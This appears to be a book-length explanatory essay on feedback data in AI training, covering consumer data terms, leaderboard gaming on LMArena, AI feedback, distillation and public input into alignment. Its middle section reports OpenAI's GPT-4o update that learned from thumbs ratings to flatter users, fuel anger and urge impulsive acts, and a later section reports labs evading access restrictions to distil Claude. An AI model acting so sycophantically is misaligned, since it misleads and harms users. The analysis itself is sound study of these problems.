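That August, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. It would keep the data for five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they didn't. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they couldn't continue using Claude until they did. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, but the law firm Goldfarb warned in *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy*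 (2025) that training would apply by default and that users who objected had to opt out. King and colleagues had counted Anthropic among the companies that trained on chats by default in May, three months before it announced the choice as something new, so at least one of these descriptions must be too simple.

Anthropic applied the five-year retention period to any feedback users submit about Claude's answers. A user who opts out of training but presses thumbs-down may therefore still give Anthropic data that it keeps for years. Anthropic's training data also includes chats reported with the feedback buttons, so pressing one can make the conversation available for training.

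The change didn't apply to companies, government bodies and schools on Anthropic's commercial plans, or to software that uses Claude through its programming interface. A lawyer who uses Claude at home has to find the right setting to keep her chats out of training, while her firm's contract keeps its chats out. This also affects what the model can learn, because people probably use chatbots differently in private than at work.

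None of these settings opens the data to anyone else. Users can let Anthropic train on their chats or refuse, but they can't use the setting to share those chats with a university or a competing developer. Anthropic says it doesn't sell users' data to third parties. That is reassuring because people tell chatbots about their health and upload private files, but the same confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking which responses users rewarded.

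Chats sometimes become public, but not in a way that would help researchers much. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared with others, then dropped the feature after an outcry. They found that Amazon also exposed shared chats to search engines, with the user's name removed.

### When OpenAI added a reward for thumbs

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

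OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

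An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer to the career prompt 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal based on thumbs scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 and the flattering one 0.69. Once thumbs count for more than about 44%, the flattering answer scores higher, and at 50% it leads by 0.75 to 0.70. Training then makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely across millions of conversations, so a moderate change in how much thumbs count can change the model's whole manner.

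Before release, OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this sort of test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, the same kind of evidence that had probably helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

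It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis early. It didn't report testing the update without the thumbs signal and with everything else unchanged. Nobody outside the company can run that test, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the ratings or the model's weights. Users could see the flattery, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days, but they couldn't find out what had caused it.

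In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good, to consider letting volunteers try some models early, and to explain its updates more fully. It did not offer to let outsiders examine the ratings.

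The episode also suggests that collecting more votes may not be enough to improve a model. ChatGPT's users are a far larger and more varied group than 40 contractors, but their ratings still seem to have made the model worse, because a thumbs-up only records whether someone liked an answer and OpenAI gave that too much influence.

### The arena that anyone can vote in

People can also rate models on arenas, public sites that no developer owns, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, with academic backing, was later called LMArena, and is now a commercial site. It ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, but it scores each model rather than each answer. The French state also runs an arena.

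In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these comparisons, called battles, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they started investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this, and some of their co-authors are at universities, but Cohere would gain from the reforms they propose.

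They estimated how much of the arena's data each group of models had received, grouping the models by licence:

| Models | Estimated share of arena data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI's | 20.4% |
| of which Google's | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

These shares are based on how often each developer's models appeared in battles. Each battle sends one prompt to two models, so a developer with a fifth of the appearances could have seen the prompts from up to two fifths of the battles.

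Singh and colleagues trace the imbalance to several causes. The site showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Some developers also had many unreleased models on the site at once, each bringing in more prompts. Finally, the site stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, so it probably explains less of the gap than the other causes.

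A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the arena sends to that model. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer can request 20% of the data from the model's battles or use what the site publishes. The public had access to 100,000 battles with their prompts and records of about 1.9 million without them.

To test how much arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from the arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and a small Llama model from Meta as the opponent. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena data greatly improved performance on arena-style questions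 but did not improve general knowledge.

One reason may be that the arena's questions repeat. About 7% of December 2024's prompts reappeared word for word in January. The questions also reflect who visits the arena. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena data therefore looks more useful for raising a model's arena ranking than for building a better model. Developers still have good reason to want the data, because high rankings bring publicity.

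Some developers could also raise their scores without manipulating votes, by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

Luck alone makes this profitable. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. If the margins are 95% intervals, the random error in one score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of two identical copies would then beat the model's true score by about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 by about 22. Real versions differ from one another, which increases the advantage. Two versions of a larger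 Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. (The paper's own simulation is less helpful, because it gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.)

Singh and colleagues accept that there are fair reasons for some of this, since developers need to try out unreleased models without revealing whose they are, and the site has to drop a model when its maker stops running it. In December 2024 the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling, but the researchers say they still saw large differences afterwards. They want the site to publish every score, including those from private tests, limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, and choose battles according to which rankings are still uncertain. These changes would make the rankings fairer and spread the data more evenly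 among developers, but visitors would still have no say in who trains on their prompts and votes.

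## Does control of feedback keep competitors out?

OpenAI's competitors can't see how ChatGPT's users react to its answers. According to a common argument, this gives OpenAI a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. A chatbot with more users collects more ratings and complaints, its developer uses them to train a better model, and the better model attracts more users. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this loop a data flywheel, predicts a winner-take-all market, and treats owning the feedback loop as the ultimate competitive advantage.

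The argument that control of feedback keeps competitors out dates from just after ChatGPT's launch. In *Closed-API vs Open-source continues*, a post on the Interconnects blog, Lambert wrote that Microsoft's backing let OpenAI run the model cheaply enough to accumulate a huge data advantage. He expected closing that gap to become an existential question for open-source developers, but he was also sure that someone would release an open-source ChatGPT within six months.

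### What the loop needs

More users don't automatically give a developer a growing lead. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical model of the AI market, has a formula for developer i's market share:

s_i = K_i^θ e^(−p_i) / Σ_k K_k^θ e^(−p_k)

If two developers charge the same price, the ratio of their market shares is (K₁/K₂)^θ, where K₁ and K₂ are the capabilities of their models and θ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in capability. A 10% lead in capability gives the leader 52% of the market if θ is 1, but 72% if θ is 10.

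Suppose that each developer gets feedback in proportion to its users, that capability grows as the amount of feedback to the power a, and that the developers are otherwise identical, an assumption that favors the moat argument. If the leader has R times as many users as a rival, its next model will be R^a times as capable and will attract R^(aθ) times as many users. The lead grows if aθ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. With θ = 10 and a = 0.15, a lead of 3 to 1 becomes 5.2 to 1 and then 11.8 to 1. With the same θ and a = 0.05, it falls to 1.7 to 1 and then 1.3 to 1. Doubling the feedback improves capability by 11% in the first case and 3.5% in the second, so the moat argument depends on how much the extra feedback improves capability.

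For common questions, more feedback probably adds little after a while. If 70% of users prefer the brisk answer to the career prompt, 100 votes measure that share with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and 10,000 votes with one of about half a point. Further votes hardly change what the model should learn. Large numbers help more with rare subjects. Suppose a subject comes up in one prompt in a million and users rate one answer in 10,000. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT would get a rating on that subject about every four days, while a competitor with a hundredth of the traffic would wait more than a year. But more ratings can make a model worse, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o in April 2025.

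The loop also needs feedback that competitors can't buy or copy and that stays useful for newer models. Preference comparisons soon become less useful because a reward model learns from pairs of answers that a particular model wrote. As that model changes in training, its answers become less like those pairs, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Lambert therefore recommends collecting comparisons of answers from recent versions of the model being trained, and notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

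A leader therefore can't rely for long on old ratings and has to keep investing in new ones to maintain any lead from feedback. The developer with the most users has an advantage because it has the largest supply of new ratings. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* finds something similar for AI capability as a whole. A leader that stops investing loses value even if its model stays exactly as good, because competitors improve. This result is for an idealised market, but it fits what Lambert describes.

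### What competitors can't easily get

Developers have good reason to keep product data to themselves. Trask and Strahm explain in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* that selling data means selling a copy, so every buyer can compete with the seller by using the data or reselling it. Large technology companies mostly keep the data they collect.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes how NVIDIA uses such data from its assistant, NVInfo. The assistant stores each question, any rephrased version of it and the user's reasons for giving feedback. NVIDIA combines these records with measurements of the responses to improve particular parts of the system. A competitor could hire people to ask similar questions, but it couldn't buy the record of what these users needed and where NVInfo failed.

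Companies that own such data may not make good use of it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes users' feedback as cheap, plentiful and rich in context, but says a lack of standards and guidance limits how much companies use it for further training. Trask and Strahm think user feedback brings only incremental improvements. They are promoting a government programme to unlock other private data, such as health records, which gives them a reason to play down feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that training on answers users had praised added only a few points over training on random chats.

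New buyers of paid feedback are at a disadvantage. Vendors favour large budgets and influential brands, according to Lambert, and buyers have to book work in popular areas such as maths and coding weeks ahead. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth. A first-time buyer may not have its training process working by then, but it keeps receiving batches that contain comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust.

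Published data can't fully replace either source. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models, but no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how it was collected. A newcomer can learn how reward models work from a textbook, but it has to learn from its own mistakes how to write good instructions for raters and which batches of data to throw away.

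*The Memory Wars* also describes an advantage that has little to do with training. A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and earlier questions can give that user better answers, which the user loses by switching. Competitors can't buy a substitute for this memory from a vendor. But memory would keep users from leaving even if OpenAI never trained on their ratings, so it isn't evidence that control of feedback keeps competitors out.

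### What competitors can use instead

The best-known direct test of whether a developer needs human comparisons is a Google paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). It used existing collections of human preferences for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and holding a harmless one. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model of the time. PaLM 2 Large wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Because models tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, it judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

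They then trained a much smaller model against each reward model and had people evaluate the results. The baseline was the same small model before this training.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred it to the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful conversation: how often people preferred it to the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
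| Harmless conversation: share of answers people rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons with a model trained on human feedback, people chose the model trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, which is no real difference. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI giving feedback also didn't have to be much stronger than the model being trained. When the two were the same size, people preferred the resulting summaries 68% of the time over the baseline's.

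The experiment used models that are now obsolete and tasks that most adults can judge, so it doesn't show how well AI feedback would replace feedback from a surgeon or a tax lawyer. The researchers also still needed people, because they chose the wording of the judge's instructions by checking its choices against a few thousand human ones per task. But a few thousand comparisons are far easier to get than ChatGPT's stream of user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

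Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data altogether and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model-scored answers, follows a simple recipe. A developer has a model score several answers to each prompt, then pairs the best one, as the chosen answer, with a random lower-scoring one. Developers can also reuse public examples of worked reasoning, as the makers of the open model Olmo 3 did with the OpenThoughts dataset. Models learn by imitating these examples, so the examples replace some of the work that contractors did when they wrote example answers for InstructGPT.

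For some tasks, a developer can make preference data without any judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem once with the rule and once without it, then marks the poem that follows the rule as better. In maths, the developer can similarly mark a correct solution as better than an incorrect one. This method works for any request with a checkable condition, but it can't determine whether the poem is moving.

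Developers that want paid human feedback can choose from many vendors. Researchers told The Information that new vendors can reach $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly, because they need only a few contracts worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars each. Anthropic has tried many vendors, and at some labs individual researchers sign their own deals. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes the data industry as low-margin and easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese vendors will fill any demand that American ones don't.

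Open-weight models from China have come close to the American leaders. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek's 2025 model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in 2026, as similar to, but not quite as capable as, the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and far cheaper. This comparison is loose and doesn't give the lag in months, but it still counts against the idea that a competitor needs ChatGPT's users to build a strong model. However, these companies may have benefited from American feedback by copying models trained on it.

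### Copying a model that has already learned

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The term originally referred to a 2015 method in which a student model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher model. Today, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, developers usually just collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to predict them. If millions of ratings have taught the teacher to ask about a user's health before giving career advice, the student can pick up that habit from the teacher's answers without its developer ever seeing a rating.

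A developer can also use the stronger model as a judge. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of making Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude worked as a reward model for DeepSeek's own training. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google also reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini that month, according to Lawfare.

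The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports. By September it had accused seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its latest counts, and the table adds MiniMax's from February:

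| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May–July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before late February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | June–July 2026 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. If so, they could learn from real users' prompts paired with a stronger model's answers, without waiting for human ratings.

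On 8 September, three American security agencies backed the general charge in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory named six companies, including StepFun, which wasn't on Anthropic's list. China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Distillation is common, and Anthropic itself says that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about fake accounts and copying without permission.

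Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. Those limits look less effective if Chinese developers can catch up without the chips. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, with confirmation from industry partners in some cases. But even an accurate count of exchanges wouldn't measure how much the copying improved anyone's model.

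Informed people disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on American models. Anthropic says the labs' advances depend on them "in significant part". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing them would do massive harm. Interconnected expects that losing them completely would set some labs back for a while, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. Outsiders can't settle the question, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

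A complete stop to training on other models' outputs also looks unlikely. Developers can buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, which blocking fake accounts doesn't prevent. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers, so developers can learn from those too. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data.

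Feedback probably gives a leading developer a modest advantage in capability. The advantage is largest for rare subjects, for expert work that can't be checked automatically, and for learning what users want from a product that no one else has. Elsewhere the advantage is smaller because competitors have many substitutes for this feedback. Computing power and talent look like stronger barriers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that developers with a lot of computing power produced many of the most notable innovations, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

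### Whose values the judge applies

A developer that replaces human raters with a judge model saves money, but its own model then learns the judge's preferences. In the statistical review's reward-model notation, AI feedback replaces P_human(A preferred to B) with P_AI(A preferred to B). If the two probabilities differ, the developer trains its model towards the wrong target.

In the earlier example, 80% of group X and 30% of group Y prefer the brisk answer to the career prompt. Suppose that a large developer builds a judge from ratings that came mostly from group X, and the judge picks the brisk answer 70% of the time. A start-up uses this judge to train a chatbot for a country where 80% of people belong to group Y and only 40% of the population would choose that answer. With 100 labels from the judge, the start-up would estimate a preference of 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points.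 Buying 100,000 labels would reduce the standard error to about 0.14 points, but the estimate would still be 30 points too high, because the judge mostly reflects group X's preferences.

Asking 200 people in that country would reveal the 30-point gap, since the standard error would be about 3.5 points. The review cites work on using a small amount of good human data in this way to correct a large amount of biased AI data. This approach would make local feedback much cheaper, but only for a developer that suspects a difference and knows which questions to check. A start-up that turned to AI feedback to avoid recruiting raters may not suspect a difference or know where to look for one.

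Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of judge matters. AI and human feedback produced equally popular summaries, but people rated the model trained on AI feedback 12 points higher on harmlessness. Whether that is an improvement depends on what counts as harm, and developers disagree about that. A judge that consistently applies one company's view will spread that view to every model trained on its feedback.

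Whoever builds a judge has limited control over how it is used, because the user writes its instructions. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from these topics. If that is right, DeepSeek used Claude's abilities for a purpose Anthropic objects to. Anthropic also warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. A developer with a clear aim can therefore override many of the teacher's values. The values most likely to pass to the new model unnoticed are those the developer never thinks about, such as how blunt to be or when to mention a doctor.

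Controlling feedback therefore gives companies much more control over AI's values than over its capability. New competitors don't necessarily bring new values, because several may have trained their models using the same few judges and teachers. OpenAI also still decides whose judgements shape ChatGPT, however many competitors it has. Users who dislike its decisions can switch to another chatbot, but they can't change those decisions.

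## Why should the public have a say in the feedback that trains AI?

Many academics and campaigners think the public should have a say in how developers train AI models. Their arguments are based on legitimacy, representation, fairness to contributors, accountability and public goods, and don't all support the same kind of public influence.

### Supplying, advising and deciding

In the career prompt example, a member of the public could supply feedback data by marking one of the two answers as better. She could advise, such as by sitting on a panel that recommends when a chatbot should bring up a user's health unasked. Or she could help decide, through a vote that the developer has to follow. Someone who supplies thousands of ratings may still have no influence on the rules, because the developer chooses the questions and decides how much the answers count.

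RLHF is a technique for getting values into a model, and it works the same way whether a few experts or the whole public chose the values. The same is true of training on a written constitution. For this reason, Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call it a misunderstanding to see RLHF as a kind of election.

The word "democratise" adds to the confusion. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that AI companies use it to mean four things: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about it. These goals can conflict. For example, a public that had a say might vote to restrict access to a drug-discovery model because the same model can help design toxins. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the research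 papers it examined on the subject didn't state the goal of democratization, and those that did mostly meant wider access.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale for how much of a decision an authority, such as a developer, has handed to a democratic process. The table applies the scale's levels to the question of when a chatbot should mention health unasked.

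| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer's staff write the rule |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the developer interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes the rule, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rule takes effect unless it is illegal or technically impossible |
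| 4 | Starts automatically | The developer has promised to call a new panel with binding powers before each major release |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when to call panels and how they work |

The public advises at level 1 and starts making decisions at level 3. A developer that collects billions of thumbs-up ratings but writes every rule itself is at level 0.

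A higher level of public control isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organisation to the decisions of people who were badly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. They think a developer has the strongest moral reason to hand over a decision when it affects outsiders who can't easily avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the cost. By that standard, the public doesn't need to vote on how brisk career advice should be, because users can ask for a longer answer. Limits on relationships between people and chatbots are better candidates, as are major changes to a model that many people depend on emotionally.

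### Legitimacy and the freedom to leave

The legitimacy argument is that AI developers need to justify their power over other people, because their choices influence what a great many people read, write and decide. Reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right, so a developer can't justify its power just by saying that its values are correct. The justification has to come from a fair procedure in which the affected people take part.

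In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) applies this to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. He accepts that Anthropic took the task seriously, but says that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". He wants public institutions to hold the authority. He had already proposed in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that members of the public deliberate on the principles for AI systems, whether a company or a public body runs them.

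*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and pretrial detention, argues that private power, like government power, shapes people's lives and so needs legitimation. But the appropriate method depends on the kind of power and on what the method costs, so OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have to hold elections.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that AI does not itself create a demand for legitimacy. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reconstruct his reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*, participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. That justification could come from coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a shared system of cooperation. In his view, AI adds none of these. For example, a court that uses software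 to help set bail was already coercive before it adopted the software.

Steingrüber and Baum explain that users have a stronger complaint about an AI's values when they have no practical alternative to it. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of its developer's values. A user who can buy the meat himself or switch to another assistant hasn't been coerced, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. But if that assistant becomes the only practical way to shop, he has a real complaint against the people who set its values. Competition might solve this problem as well as a vote would, because users can avoid assistants they object to as long as several with different values are available for every purpose.

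Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts rely on it. That may be true of AI in general, but it doesn't show that anyone has to accept ChatGPT's approach to career advice. Ovadya and colleagues have a better reply. They agree that users should make most choices for themselves, but point out that switching is hard when a model comes as part of a device or service, that other people bear some of the effects, and that people's choices in the moment can differ from what they would want on reflection. For example, a job applicant can't choose which chatbot an employer uses to summarise her application, and the users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it.

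Switching may also change less than users expect, because competing models may have learned from the same few judges and teachers. Steingrüber and Baum themselves want safeguards against AI systems whose values are too uniform.

Even where developers do coerce people, a vote might not make the coercion legitimate. Somebody has to set the rules before the vote, and some of the people affected could reasonably reject them. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on principles too general to guide a model.

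Experts might be able to justify their choices without a vote and without proof of which values are right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, whose work Steingrüber and Baum discuss, defend a rule for acting under moral uncertainty called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Under this rule, a decision-maker gives each moral theory a probability, scores every option under each theory, and chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose a developer gives 60% to a theory on which the user's request comes first, and the brisk career answer scores 10 under it while the one that mentions a doctor scores 7. The developer gives 40% to a theory on which health comes first, where the scores are 2 and 10. The brisk answer gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the other gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2, so the developer should prefer the answer that mentions a doctor, even though the brisk one scores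 higher under the more probable theory. The method is principled, but the result depends on who picks the probabilities and scores, and the legitimacy argument was about that kind of authority.

If the argument holds, it supports a binding vote, because a developer that can ignore a panel's advice still decides alone. But it holds only for decisions that people can't easily escape, which excludes much of what raters judge.

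Large developers can probably afford to consult the public, since they already spend heavily on paid feedback. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that even a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for fast public input. The demand on participants' time may be a stronger objection than cost. Himmelreich warns that participation uses so many resources that it leads to injustices of its own. Unpaid consultations presumably favour people with free time.

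### Representation and majorities

The representation argument is that if people's values differ and a model learns from whoever rates its answers, a narrow pool of raters will give everyone a model with narrow values. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of legitimate power. Huang, Papyshev and Wong, quoted by Steingrüber and Baum, warn that AI built without a broad process can disproportionately reflect the interests of specific groups and worsen existing inequalities. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, made a similar point when he defended releasing the company's image generator openly. According to Seger and colleagues, he said that nobody besides the Vietnamese knows what is best for people in Vietnam.

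A representative sample would fix the narrow pool, but it wouldn't protect minorities. Suppose group X makes up 80% of the population, and most of its members prefer the brisk career answer. Training on a perfectly representative sample can still give almost everyone that answer. Most people in group Y want the other answer but would hardly ever get it.

Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises "homogenizing democracy". Its supporters believe the majority holds the true values, and they want to organise society around them and push ideological minorities into going along. Supporters of wider participation can answer that majority rule is only one part of democracy. Seger and colleagues also count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic methods, and say that public discussion can show which questions are better left to local decisions.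 A developer could let users or communities choose how often career advice mentions health. But communities need a common rule on harm to third parties, such as whether a chatbot will write abuse about an ethnic minority, because one community's choice would affect others.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, give reasons for including people that are not only about improving the model. One is the empirical finding that people care about how decision-makers treat them during a procedure. Another comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that the main forms of injustice are domination and oppression. Wielinga and Buijsman also consider the worry about epistemic exploitation, where marginalised people are expected to keep explaining their experiences for other people's benefit. Paying them would remove part of that worry.

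Opening a website to everyone wouldn't produce a representative sample either. Seger and colleagues note that participants in open processes usually select themselves, so they have only a weak claim to speak for the public. They think participants have a stronger claim if they are chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to make the group resemble the population.

Companies can easily accept the representation argument, because it mainly supports having the public supply data. A developer could hire a more representative sample of raters and still make every other decision itself.

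### What lay people can judge

Critics also doubt that ordinary people are competent to judge specialist or safety questions. For example, a vote won't answer whether lost enthusiasm can be a symptom of depression, because that is a medical question.

Some defenders of democracy appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose independently between two options and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters it is almost always right. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Voters who all believe the same myth aren't independent, so adding more of them doesn't help.

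Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem applies to experts too. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 92% of the time, more often than the 101 lay voters. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. This assumption fits poorly with the legitimacy argument, which starts from doubt about whether questions of value have right answers.

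A better defence of public input is that the public and experts can contribute different things. The journalism centre Publix argues that good collective decisions about AI need people's values as well as technical expertise. For example, doctors can say how often lost enthusiasm is a sign of illness, while the public can say how much unrequested health advice it would tolerate for the sake of the people who need it. Steingrüber and Baum describe an arrangement in which the public says which considerations matter, and experts add any that are missing or veto particular ones. They conclude that such hybrids may suit at least some uses of AI better than rule by experts or the public alone.

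The two kinds of judgement are harder to separate on safety questions. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the public might help decide what safety standards a more capable model must meet before release. People can reasonably say how much risk they will accept, but they need specialists to estimate the risk. Many of the specialists who know an unreleased model work for its developer, and a panel that heard only from those specialists could approve whatever the developer had planned.

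### Contribution and reward

The contribution argument is that people whose judgements make a model more valuable should get a share of that value or some control over the model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a public trust that would collect text from the internet and license it to developers for a percentage of their revenue. Siddarth wrote *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* for the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI. In it, Siddarth suggests data cooperatives, and models for particular industries that the workers there would own.

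A trust that collects public text would miss most feedback data, because developers keep users' ratings on their own servers. One can also object to the claim itself, because paid raters agreed to a price and users get a chatbot in return, often for free. Each person's contribution is also tiny. Suppose a developer received 250,000 ratings a day and set aside $100 million a year for the people who gave them. They would earn about $1.10 per rating, and the payment would tempt people to rate carelessly.

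A defender can reply that a group's contribution may be large even when no single member's is. Many contributors also had little say over the terms. "Victoria", the rater whose project cut the time allowed for each task, couldn't bargain over the change, and many users allowed training on their chats only because they didn't change a default setting. The argument is therefore more convincing as a demand for fair terms than as a claim to own part of the model.

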